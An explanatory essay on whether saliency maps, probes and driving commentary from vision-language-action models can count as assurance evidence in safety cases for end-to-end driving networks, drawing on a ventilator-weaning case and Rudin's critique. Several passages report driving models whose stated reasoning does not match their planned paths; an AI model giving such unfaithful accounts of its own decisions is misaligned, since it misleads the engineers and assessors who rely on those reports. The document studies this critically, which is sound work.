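# Whether post-hoc explanations can count as assurance evidence for learned driving systems

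## Safety cases and post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a trained machine-learning model did, obtained without redesigning the model. For a learned driving system, it could be a heatmap over the camera image, a reading from the network's internal numbers, or a written reason for the manoeuvre. A driving network outputs a planned path without explaining it, so safety engineers, crash investigators and regulators all have reason to want such accounts. They disagree about whether an explanation can count as assurance evidence, meaning a test result, analysis or record that a developer cites to support or challenge a safety claim. Some would accept explanations alongside test results, others would exclude them, and others would use them only to suggest further tests.

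### End-to-end driving networks

For a long time, engineers built self-driving software as a chain of modules. One module detected the objects around the car, the next predicted their movements, another planned a path, and the last turned the path into steering and braking. Each module passed on a result that a person could read, such as a list of objects and their positions. If the car drove at a pedestrian, an engineer could check the log to see whether the pedestrian was missing from the list or the planner had ignored a pedestrian who was on it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) presents this traceability as the advantage of the modular design. The disadvantage is that an early module's mistakes pass to every later one and accumulate.

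An end-to-end driving network is a single trained model that turns sensor data into vehicle motion. An early example is PilotNet, built by the chip company NVIDIA. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car* (2017) describes how NVIDIA's engineers recorded images from a front-facing camera together with the human driver's steering angle at each moment, then trained a network to output the angle from the image, without writing any rules about lane markings. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a later NVIDIA model that takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion and outputs 64 future positions at ten per second, a little over six seconds of driving.

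Such networks now drive on public roads. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software uses a single network for city streets in place of more than 300,000 lines of C++, according to release notes reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Tesla extended this approach to highways at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The British company Wayve, whose driving software is also end-to-end, began supervised rides for Uber passengers in London this September (Wayve, 2026).

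InsideEVs reported that Elon Musk said, while demonstrating version 12, "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout". That is literally true, and it is why an engineer cannot trace a network's error to a line of code. The network's code is a generic program that multiplies and adds, and it runs the same way whether or not the car stops for a pedestrian. The behaviour comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. NVIDIA says its recent Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion of them. Training adjusts them together to reduce error over a large set of examples, so no single parameter holds the rule about crossings. A programmer can correct a faulty line and argue that the fault is gone, but a network's developer has to retrain it on more data and then test everything again, because the same parameters are used in every other situation.

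There is also no detailed specification of safe behaviour to check the parameters against. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that training data takes its place.

Modular and end-to-end driving systems are less distinct than they sound. The perception module in a modular car is usually a neural network too, so engineers cannot trace a decision through it. Atakishiyev and colleagues also describe a hybrid, modular end-to-end planning, in which engineers keep several modules but train them towards the planning goal.

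### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. The American standard UL 4600, which covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in a given application and environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) quotes this definition and divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. Developers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence bears directly on each. The reasoning is usually inductive, meaning that true premises support the conclusion but do not guarantee it.

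The example below, with invented details and figures, is a small safety case for the claim "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings in its ODD". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is meant to drive.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings in its ODD: city streets, daylight, dry or wet, up to 50 km/h. |
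| Argument | The test approaches mix speeds, weather, crossing layouts and pedestrian behaviour in roughly the proportions the car will meet, so the failure rate in testing predicts the failure rate on the road. |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated and test-track approaches without a failure to yield; a record of how the team chose them; logs from supervised road driving. |

Three thousand independent approaches without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand, but only if the approaches resemble those on the road. Burton writes the general condition as 1 − λ > AC, where λ is the share of in-scope test inputs on which the system breaks its guarantee and AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate the developer will tolerate. Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise how often each situation occurs in real traffic, so any measured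 λ is an approximation.

The ordinary words in the claim also need defining. NVIDIA's labelling scheme in *Alpamayo-R1* defines "yield" as slowing or stopping to concede priority to particular road users, including pedestrians. Section 26 of the German road traffic regulations requires more foresight. As *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) explains, a driver must give way to people who foreseeably intend to use the crossing, so a car that slows only for people already on it would not comply. The paper infers that intention from a person's position near the crossing.

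A requirement to detect pedestrians must also specify the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many frames in a row the detector can miss before the car does something unsafe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, gives the example of a detector that must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The method turns this requirement into a limit on the network's output, so that no bounding box may exceed the smallest box containing the whole person by more than 10% in any dimension. An end-to-end network may not draw boxes, in which case the requirement has to apply to the planned path.

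Published safety cases take this form. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned pedestrian-recognition component for emergency braking. The safety case's top claim is that the component meets its share of the system's safety requirements within the ODD.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) suggests a possible one for the miniature case, citing a study by Li and colleagues for a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children or have darker skin. If the 3,000 approaches used only adult, light-skinned dummies, the argument in the table fails even though every test result is correct. The assessor, a person or body independent of the developers, judges the safety case and is responsible for finding such gaps. Conformance to UL 4600 involves both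 self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

Four documents cover different parts of road vehicle safety. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation, such as a network that misses a person half hidden by a van. The person's half-hidden position is a triggering condition, a circumstance in a scenario that sets off the hazardous response. Burton finds SOTIF the better fit for trained models, because conventional software methods catch errors like a division by zero but are poorly suited to catching gaps in what a network learned. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI elements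 inside the vehicle. It was still a draft when Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed the field, and ISO published it in December 2024. UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole system, which according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) includes infrastructure, support processes and maintenance. It leaves the choice of technology to the developer. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for the higher levels of automation and adds ISO 5083, another framework for automated driving, alongside UL 4600.

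### Three explanations of one braking event

Suppose a car with an end-to-end network approaches a zebra crossing at 40 km/h on a wet afternoon. A pedestrian waits at the right-hand kerb, 30 metres ahead. The network plans a path that slows and stops short of the stripes, and the car follows it. An engineer with the log wants to know why the car braked, and has three tools. (The event and its figures are invented.)

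A saliency map is an image overlay that gives each region of the input a score meant to show how much that region mattered to the output. One way to make it is for a program to grey out a small square of the camera image, rerun the network, record how far the planned speed changes, and repeat this for each square. If the network plans to reach a crossing at walking pace when it receives the full image, but at 32 km/h when a grey square hides the pedestrian, the program colours that square red. Other methods trace the output's sensitivity backwards through the network's layers, or fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around that one image. All of them produce a picture, in this case with a red patch over the pedestrian and a fainter one over the crossing's stripes. PilotNet's engineers built a tool of this kind partly to "create trust that the system is paying attention to the essential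 cues". The map contains only locations and scores, so it is the person looking at it who identifies the red patch as a pedestrian.

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made simulated street scenes that were identical except for one feature, such as whether a pedestrian stood ahead, and repeated this at distances from 5 to 50 metres. They fed the scenes to small models that answer questions about images, then trained a linear classifier as the probe, to distinguish the scenes using only the activations. For the braking event, such a probe would output something like "pedestrian present, 97%", and one trained on distances might output "29 metres".

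The read-out shows that the information was available inside the network. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) states that successful decoding alone does not establish that the model uses the decoded information. Theodoridis and colleagues found this gap in some models, which gave wrong answers about a scene although a probe could read the right answer from their activations.

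Driving commentary is text that a language-conditioned driving model produces about the scene and its reasons for acting. These models are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs, and they take camera images and text as input and output both language and a driving path. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a VLA that writes its reasoning first and then generates the path conditional on that text. For the braking event, it might write "Slow to yield to the pedestrian waiting at the crossing on the right." Commentary is the easiest of the three to read and the only one phrased as a reason. Atakishiyev and colleagues class it as intrinsic, because the developer has to build the language output into the model, and class saliency maps as post-hoc. The difference matters little to an assessor, who receives either kind of explanation with a finished model and has to check it against what the model did.

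That check is about faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. It can be either one without the other. If the network in the example braked for the painted stripes and would have braked at an empty crossing, the commentary about the pedestrian is plausible but unfaithful. If a saliency map highlighted a lamp post, most engineers would doubt the map, but it could be faithful, in which case it would be especially useful. Unfaithful commentary has been found in a current driving model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a case in which altering a camera image changed the stated reasoning of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 while the planned paths stayed about the same.

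Explanations differ in scope as well as faithfulness. A local explanation concerns one input, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour across many. The red patch, the 97% and the sentence about the pedestrian are all local. Even if all three are faithful, they describe only one scene on a wet afternoon, whereas the claim about yielding covers every crossing in the ODD.

### Three uses, and a test of evidence

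Post-hoc explanations have three proposed uses, all of them disputed. In hazard analysis, engineers look for ways the system could cause harm before it does. If a heat map is red over the brake lights of the car in front and blank over the pedestrian, they could test the same crossing with no car in front. In crash investigation, an explanation computed from the logged camera images would help investigators work out why a particular car hit a particular person. Kuznietsov and colleagues expect that kind of traceability to help insurers and regulators settle liability. In a safety case, the developer would cite explanations as support for a claim, for instance that the car slows at crossings because of the people there. A misleading explanation wastes a few days of testing in hazard analysis, but it can put blame in the wrong place after a crash, and in a safety case it can help put an unsafe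 car on the road.

The likelihood ratio can test the evidence in all three. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, one with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and one with a ratio of 1 does neither. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

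An engineer might take a saliency map that highlights a pedestrian in red as evidence that the network relies on the pedestrian when it brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a map appears 90% of the time when the network relies on the pedestrian and 60% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, so an engineer who began at 50% confidence should move to 60%, a modest gain. If the second figure is instead 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and confidence rises only to a little over 51%. The map then provides almost no evidence, although it looks the same.

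The value of a sensible-looking map as evidence depends on how often the method produces such maps for networks that do not rely on pedestrians. Inspecting the map cannot reveal this rate, which can easily be high. A network that brakes for the stripes of a crossing will often produce a red patch that spills over the person standing beside them, and a method that favours strong outlines will tend to pick out human figures whatever the network does. To measure the rate, a researcher has to run the method on networks shown not to rely on pedestrians and count how often the maps still look sensible.

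An explanation map that looks wrong can be stronger evidence than one that looks right. With the first pair of invented numbers, a map that looks wrong appears 10% of the time when the network relies on the pedestrian and 40% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so seeing such a map lowers confidence that the network relies on the pedestrian from 50% to 20%. A map that looks right raises it only to 60%. This difference gives some support to using explanations as leads for further investigation.

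A sensible saliency map is much weaker evidence if the developer picked it from several. Suppose a developer tries three saliency methods and puts the best-looking map in the file. Each method produces a sensible map 90% of the time if the network relies on the pedestrian and 60% of the time if it does not. If the methods err independently, at least one map will be sensible 99.9% of the time in the first case and 93.6% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.07. An assessor who does not know about the other two maps would use a ratio of 1.5.

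The evidence weakens further between reliance on the pedestrian and the claim in the safety case, which is about yielding. A network can rely on the pedestrian every time it brakes and still miss one person in fifty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of networks that yield reliably enough also rely on the pedestrian in a sampled braking event, and that 70% of the inadequate ones do too, because they also brake for people most of the time. If the map provides evidence about yielding only through reliance, it looks sensible in 88.5% of the adequate networks and 81% of the inadequate ones. The ratio falls from 1.5 for reliance to 1.09 for yielding. Burton says a safety argument has to establish this link by showing a clear correlation between the property under study, the accuracy of the method that measures it, and the safety-relevant failures that remain. Burton classes heatmaps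 among the measures that may not directly capture what leads to errors, and uses them to complement or add confidence to other analyses.

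## The case for counting explanations as evidence

People who want post-hoc explanations in a safety case argue that test results plus explanations make a stronger case than test results alone. They rarely claim that explanations would be enough on their own. Much of the detailed work comes from the University of York, and the fullest worked example is medical. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety argument for a neural network that advises doctors on when to take patients off ventilators.

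### Right for the right reasons

Road testing takes a long time to encounter rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that one crossing approach in 50,000 involves a pedestrian at a crossing whose stripes have worn away. A campaign of 3,000 approaches, sampled in proportion to real traffic, would have about a 6% chance of including even one. Simulation can produce the scene on demand, but only if somebody thinks to build it. Adelard, a safety-case consultancy, considers a "drive to safety" strategy, which relies on trials and experience, unlikely to succeed by itself.

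Because every crossing in the campaign had both people and painted stripes, a network that brakes for people and one that brakes for stripes could both pass all 3,000 approaches. That result is equally probable for either network, so its likelihood ratio between them is 1, and another 3,000 approaches at painted crossings would leave it at 1. A saliency map with a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence, but it does help show which network the developer has. Supporters want to know whether a network is "right for the right reasons", meaning that it reaches correct outputs through features that will still matter in situations nobody tested.

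McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, trained two kinds of neural network on records from 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. On 231 further admissions, one network was 86.5% accurate and the other 87.1%. They then applied DeepLIFT, an explanation method that scores each input by its effect on the output. It showed that the slightly more accurate network gave weight to age and gender, while the other gave almost none to either and more to the patient's breathing and the ventilator's settings, which is closer to how a clinician would decide. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone is not enough to judge a model for a safety-critical setting.

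The example shows that networks with nearly equal scores can reason differently, but not that the one with the more clinical reasoning makes fewer mistakes on new patients, which a safety case would need to show. Age might be a perfectly good predictor. Similarly, showing that a driving network relies on pedestrians in its input doesn't show that it yields to them.

### Evidence of a different kind

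Safety engineers like diverse evidence because a single flaw can spoil every item of the same kind. If a simulator draws pedestrians with unrealistically crisp outlines, all simulated approaches to pedestrians are suspect, no matter how many were run. Evidence that would fail for different reasons protects the argument. If a test campaign has a likelihood ratio of 10 and an explanation has a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 15, provided that their errors are independent.

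Jia and colleagues count explainability as one of six dimensions of safety, alongside performance, robustness, data management, the human-machine interface and other safety controls. A network can score well on one dimension and badly on another. Kuznietsov and colleagues list validation among the uses of explainable AI in driving, and describe explainability as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. McDermid and colleagues think assurance for machine learning is unlikely to become as rigorous as the standards for conventional software, so explanations may in time take on a greater role.

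How independent explanations are from tests depends on the inputs. Flaws in a dataset affect the DeepLIFT scores averaged over it, and a simulator's crisp outlines affect a heatmap of a simulated street. Explanations are more independent when engineers compute them on scenes that the tests left out. This is easy to do because a saliency map, unlike a test, does not need a known correct answer for each scene. A developer could compute maps for thousands of hours of unlabelled road recordings, though somebody would still have to judge them.

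### Questioning a model that gives reasons

Driving commentary gives supporters another argument. In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA engineers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) contrast vision-language-action models with planners that output only a path. Their example is a model that writes "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane." They argue that, for engineers working under SOTIF or ISO/PAS 8800, such a model "can be interrogated, audited, and trusted" in ways that a black-box planner cannot. They regard commentary as the model's reasoning itself and saliency maps as approximations of it.

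Explanations could help engineers identify triggering conditions under SOTIF. Suppose fog, one such condition, degrades the camera images and the model loses track of the car in front. Its commentary might change to "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear", and its path would change too. An engineer reading the commentary could see that the model had lost track of the car in front, whereas the path alone would show only that the vehicle did not slow down.

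This works only if the text and the path go wrong together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested that by corrupting camera images and comparing how the text and the path changed. They found a link but call it "correlational rather than causal". Both may depend on something earlier in the network, with neither controlling the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the model reported that the lane was clear with essentially the same confidence whether its images were clean or corrupted. An auditor can question such a model, but calling it "trusted" requires that its answers be reliable.

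### A worked argument: weaning patients from ventilators

A patient on invasive ventilation has a tube in the windpipe, and removing it is called extubation. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues' network uses 25 features, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready for extubation in the next hour. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

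They first had to justify using an opaque model. Their network scored 0.923 on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, which clinicians can inspect directly, scored 0.827. They chose the network and used three post-hoc methods to make up for its opacity.

Influence functions helped them to choose the training data. The method estimates how the error on one test case would change if one training case counted slightly more:

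influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error that training minimises, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving the training case z more weight would make the prediction for z_test worse. The team was unsure whether to include patients who had needed the tube back within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed it too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed. Of the 15 training cases that did most to worsen this prediction, three were patients who had needed the tube back, and the team left the whole group out. This is weak evidence, because the team tested only one patient,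 and three in fifteen is informative only if such patients made up much less than a fifth of the training data.

DeepLIFT showed which features mattered overall. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, here one with every feature at its minimum, and divides the difference among the inputs. Averaged over the dataset, scores were highest for the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen fraction and the ventilator mode, followed by two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking matched a published weaning checklist, and the clinicians the team asked agreed with it.

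To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues used DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, which are slightly altered inputs that would reverse the prediction. In one case, the network rated a 78-year-old woman 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, where anything above 0.5 means stay. DiCE returned three counterfactuals for her, and the smallest changed five features and lowered the rating to 0.44. Jia and colleagues took the need for five changes as a sign of robustness, but a search that returns three examples could have missed a smaller change.

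The safety argument puts these results under particular claims:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | Left undeveloped |
| Choice of algorithm | The choice weighs performance against explainability | Scores of the competing models |
| Training | Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions, with more evidence needed |
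| Validation | Performance is adequate | Scores of the competing models |
| Validation | The software is correctly built | Left undeveloped |
| Validation | The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient, with more needed |
| Validation | The network relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT scores, the checklist, clinicians' opinions |

Explanations appear under three of the seven claims, and each serves a narrow purpose. A DeepLIFT chart is cited to support a claim about which factors the network uses, not as evidence that the network is safe. The argument needs the other claims as well. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in safety assurance but not sufficient on their own, and that a system like theirs will often need clinical trials before use.

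The argument also includes claims that DeepLIFT and DiCE were reasonable choices. Including these claims is good practice because it lets an assessor challenge them. They are supported by general reasons, such as DeepLIFT's ability to handle jumps in a network's gradients. Evidence that DeepLIFT gives faithful scores for this particular network would be stronger.

### What carries over to driving

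This form of argument transfers well to driving. A developer could support the claim about yielding with both test results and the explanation "the car slows at crossings because of the people there", and add a separate claim that the explanation method suits the network. Jia and colleagues also advise regenerating explanations whenever the model changes, which matters for cars that receive software updates.

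Influence functions can also help a team that trains a network on human driving decide whether to keep recordings of drivers who failed to yield. The York team faced a similar decision about patients who needed the tube back. For a model with 34 billion parameters, however, the matrix H would have more than 10²¹ entries, so engineers would have to use approximations and show that these were good enough.

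The global ranking of features does not carry over to camera images. Each of the 25 clinical inputs means the same thing for every patient, so an average score for "oxygen fraction" makes sense. The same pixel position, however, may show a child in one frame and a lamp post in the next, so averaging heatmaps over a thousand drives would produce a blur. Measuring how much pedestrians matter overall requires first identifying the regions that contain them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted image regions may not match human concepts, and for images they suggest methods that measure the importance of predefined concepts.

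Doctors also had a checklist before the network existed. Traffic law is a partial equivalent, since it requires drivers to respond to people near a crossing and lets them ignore a billboard, but it does not rank the cues.

The ventilator network only advises a clinician, who can disregard the advice if the explanation looks odd, whereas a driving network acts within a fraction of a second. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given at the moment of decision would be useful to drivers, and suggest that they are better used for incident analysis. In a driverless car, explanations can therefore reduce risk before release or after an incident, but they cannot prompt a person to overrule a bad decision in time.

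### Matching explanations to audiences

McDermid and colleagues also argue that the right method depends on who is asking and why. The rows below condense the parts of their scheme most relevant to driving. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model makes a mistake.

| Audience | When | Purpose | What to explain, and example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Before approval | Confidence, compliance | The whole model: interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential training cases |
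| Company seeking approval | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance, improvement | As for the regulator |
| Accident investigator | After the incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | The whole model and the single decision: feature scores, counterfactuals |
| User | At the time of the decision | Challenge, consent, control | The single decision: feature scores |

The regulator's row includes no explanations of single decisions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to put heatmaps of individual scenes into a safety case. Of the methods it does include, interpretable models are not post-hoc explanations, and McDermid and colleagues say that adversarial examples and influential cases are best used during training. Even so, their comparison of the two ventilator networks relies on feature scores, which they think regulators should see. The two positions are compatible if the scores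 describe the model as a whole, as they do for patient records. Scores like that are hard to produce for camera images.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) turns the same concern into a template for an argument. The template's top claim, as given in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), is "The {ML Model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}", where the developer fills in the braces. The developer first asks why the project needs interpretability and sets requirements to match. One example, from Ward's guidance in *Interpretability techniques*, is that "Local decisions can be explained to identify the cause of accidents after they occur". The developer then chooses methods that meet the requirements, puts the explanations in a form the audience can use, and evaluates them.

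For the crossing, a completed claim might read, "The braking network is sufficiently explainable to crash investigators, for collisions with pedestrians on city streets." An assessor can challenge each part of that sentence. But the claim is about interpretability, so a network could satisfy it and still hit people, as long as investigators could work out why. To use the template in a safety case, a developer needs a further argument linking explainability to safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the template, but that does not show that a car maker has used it.

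### What supporters still have to show

Supporters need evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jia and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed measures for this. They cite one evaluation in which plain gradient maps passed a sanity check, and another in which the same maps did not stand out among the methods compared. For driving, an obvious check is to train a network to brake for stripes and see whether the explanation method identifies the stripes as the reason for braking.

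The case also requires showing that explanations generalise. The appeal to rare events makes this harder because it relies on explanations to support conclusions about untested scenes. A faithful map of a pedestrian in daylight helps at the worn crossing only if the network uses the same features there. Jia and colleagues left their robustness claim open because they had examined only one patient, and an ODD of city streets contains far more variety than an intensive-care unit's records.

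Finally, the people who read explanations have to use them well. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* separates whether an explanation suits its audience from whether it is faithful, and McDermid and colleagues warn that presenting interpretations as more rigorous than they are encourages unjustified trust. The relevant comparison is between assessors who receive only test results and assessors who also receive explanations. If the second group does not reject more of the unsafe networks, or approves more of them because the heatmaps look sensible, the explanations have lengthened the safety case without improving it.

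## The case for excluding explanations, and for using them only as leads

Supporters of explanations accept that they must still show that the explanations are faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this can never be fully shown. Some safety engineers would exclude even a faithful explanation because they consider it the wrong kind of evidence for a claim about how a car behaves. A more lenient view is that explanations can raise doubts about a system but never settle them.

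### Explanations as imperfect copies

Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the copy matched the original on every input, the developer could use the copy instead. People want an explanation because the original is too complicated to follow, so the copy has to be simpler, and the two must differ on some inputs. In Rudin's words, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, which would be 300 out of 3,000 crossing approaches. A reader who can't tell which 300 are wrong can't rely on the explanation for any of them.

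The argument proves less than it seems to. An explanation that copies the network must differ from it somewhere, but one that was wrong only in snow would be adequate for a car whose ODD excludes snow. A saliency map isn't really a copy, because it doesn't output a speed or a path that could differ from the network's. It can be right about the part of the network's behavior it shows while leaving out most of the rest.

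Two of Rudin's other objections are harder to answer. One is that a copy can match the original's outputs for different reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and the copy could have used race as a stand-in for them. Similarly, if nearly every pedestrian in a set of driving recordings stands beside painted stripes, a copy that brakes for stripes will agree on almost every frame with a network that brakes for people, and that agreement will give the developer confidence in the wrong explanation.

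The other objection is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. On the road, the red patch over a person at the kerb could look identical whether the network classified that person as about to cross or as waiting for a bus. Rudin also complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct answer. An assessor could ask for the map for "keep speed" alongside the one for "slow down". If the two matched, they would be weak evidence of why the network chose to slow down.

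Rudin proposes using interpretable models, whose form developers restrict so that people can follow the actual calculation. For predicting rearrest, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models exposed faults in the data and improved the results by more than the choice of algorithm did. Rudin's theoretical argument for expecting accurate interpretable models is that a finite dataset usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

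On this basis, Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify for deployment.

### Behavioural claims need behavioural evidence

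The safety engineer's objection would hold even if explanations were perfect. "The vehicle yields to pedestrians" is a claim about where the car goes. Each test in which the car approaches a pedestrian checks that claim directly, and one failure to yield counts against it. A heatmap doesn't check the claim, because failing to yield counts against it even if the map is red over the pedestrian, and stopping correctly is consistent with it even if the map is red over a lamp post.

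Explanations also take more work to authenticate than test logs. For any use of evidence, the safety-case templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the claim that a report shows some fact from the claim that the report is trustworthy. For a test log, the second claim needs calibrated instruments and a record of the software version. For a saliency map, it needs experiments showing that the method is faithful to this particular network, and somebody then has to vouch for the experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". A developer might do better to spend the effort on more tests.

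Some explanation methods are also tests, though. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi et al. (2026) interpret the causal analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring interventions, in which somebody changes one thing and records the effect, rather than associations. A probe read-out is an association, but greying out part of an image and rerunning the network is an intervention. Someone who strictly excludes explanations could therefore reject the resulting heatmap but accept the measurements behind it, such as the planned speed with and without the pedestrian greyed out, while objecting that cars don't encounter such images on the road.

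The bigger difficulty for excluding explanations is that behavioural evidence also has gaps. Burton expects that measuring the failure rate directly will typically not be enough, because the strength of black-box testing depends on the complexity of the operating domain. The crossing with worn-away stripes is one such gap. Supporters of exclusion can reasonably answer that the developer should deliberately test an unpainted crossing, but somebody first has to suspect that the paint matters.

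### What a readable design would cost

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are often tables with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin gives the example of a prototype network that identifies birds. It compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Those sums are the network's actual calculation, and prototype networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from.

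A version for pedestrian crossings could compare the figure at the kerb with stored images of waiting pedestrians. But the network also learns its measure of similarity, so an engineer would see that it rated two patches as alike without seeing why. Identifying a bird in one photograph is also much simpler than planning several seconds of driving among moving people.

The nearest thing to a readable car is a modular one, which produces a list of detected objects. The list omits whatever its categories don't cover, perhaps a ball rolling out between parked cars, which an end-to-end network could have used. It is hard to measure whether that loss makes the car less safe. Suppose the readable car fails to yield once in 500 approaches and the black box once in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 23,500 approaches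 with each car. A developer would therefore struggle to prove that no equally safe readable design exists, as would a regulator trying to prove the opposite. Rudin's proposal also applies only when the two perform equally well, so it gives no guidance if the readable car hits more people.

A car whose workings people can read still needs validation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that some learned vision systems "may be intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though engineers could in principle write checkable properties for planning. A modular car with a perfectly legible planner could still depend on a camera network that nobody can verify, and would still have to make its 3,000 approaches. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to reduce the trust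 that any learned component needs, for instance by adding a separate safety monitor that checks the vehicle and its surroundings. They caution against assuming that the monitor and the component will fail independently.

Some driving researchers want to build the explanation into the network instead. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites failures of saliency maps as a reason to use designs that produce the action and a verbal explanation in the same pass through the network. These designs do not meet Rudin's standard, which requires the explanation to be the calculation itself. The two outputs can still disagree, as the stated reasoning and planned paths of Alpamayo 1.5 did.

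### Using an explanation as a lead

The leads-only position uses explanations to decide what to test, a task that exclusion doesn't address. Suppose a saliency map highlights the stripes of a crossing but not the pedestrian. The engineer records the doubt that the car brakes for the stripes and runs two tests, one with a pedestrian at an unpainted crossing and one with an empty painted crossing. If the car drives on in the first test, the developer has found a hazard and has to fix it. If it yields in the first and doesn't brake in the second, across enough repetitions, the doubt is resolved. Either way, the safety case includes the test results and can leave out the map.

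Under the leads-only rule, a developer may not use an explanation to dismiss a failure. Suppose the car fails to yield to a wheelchair user in one run. The developer produces a heatmap with the wheelchair in red and argues that the network had registered the person, so the failure was a fluke. The heatmap does not count as evidence, and the developer has to run more approaches with wheelchair users.

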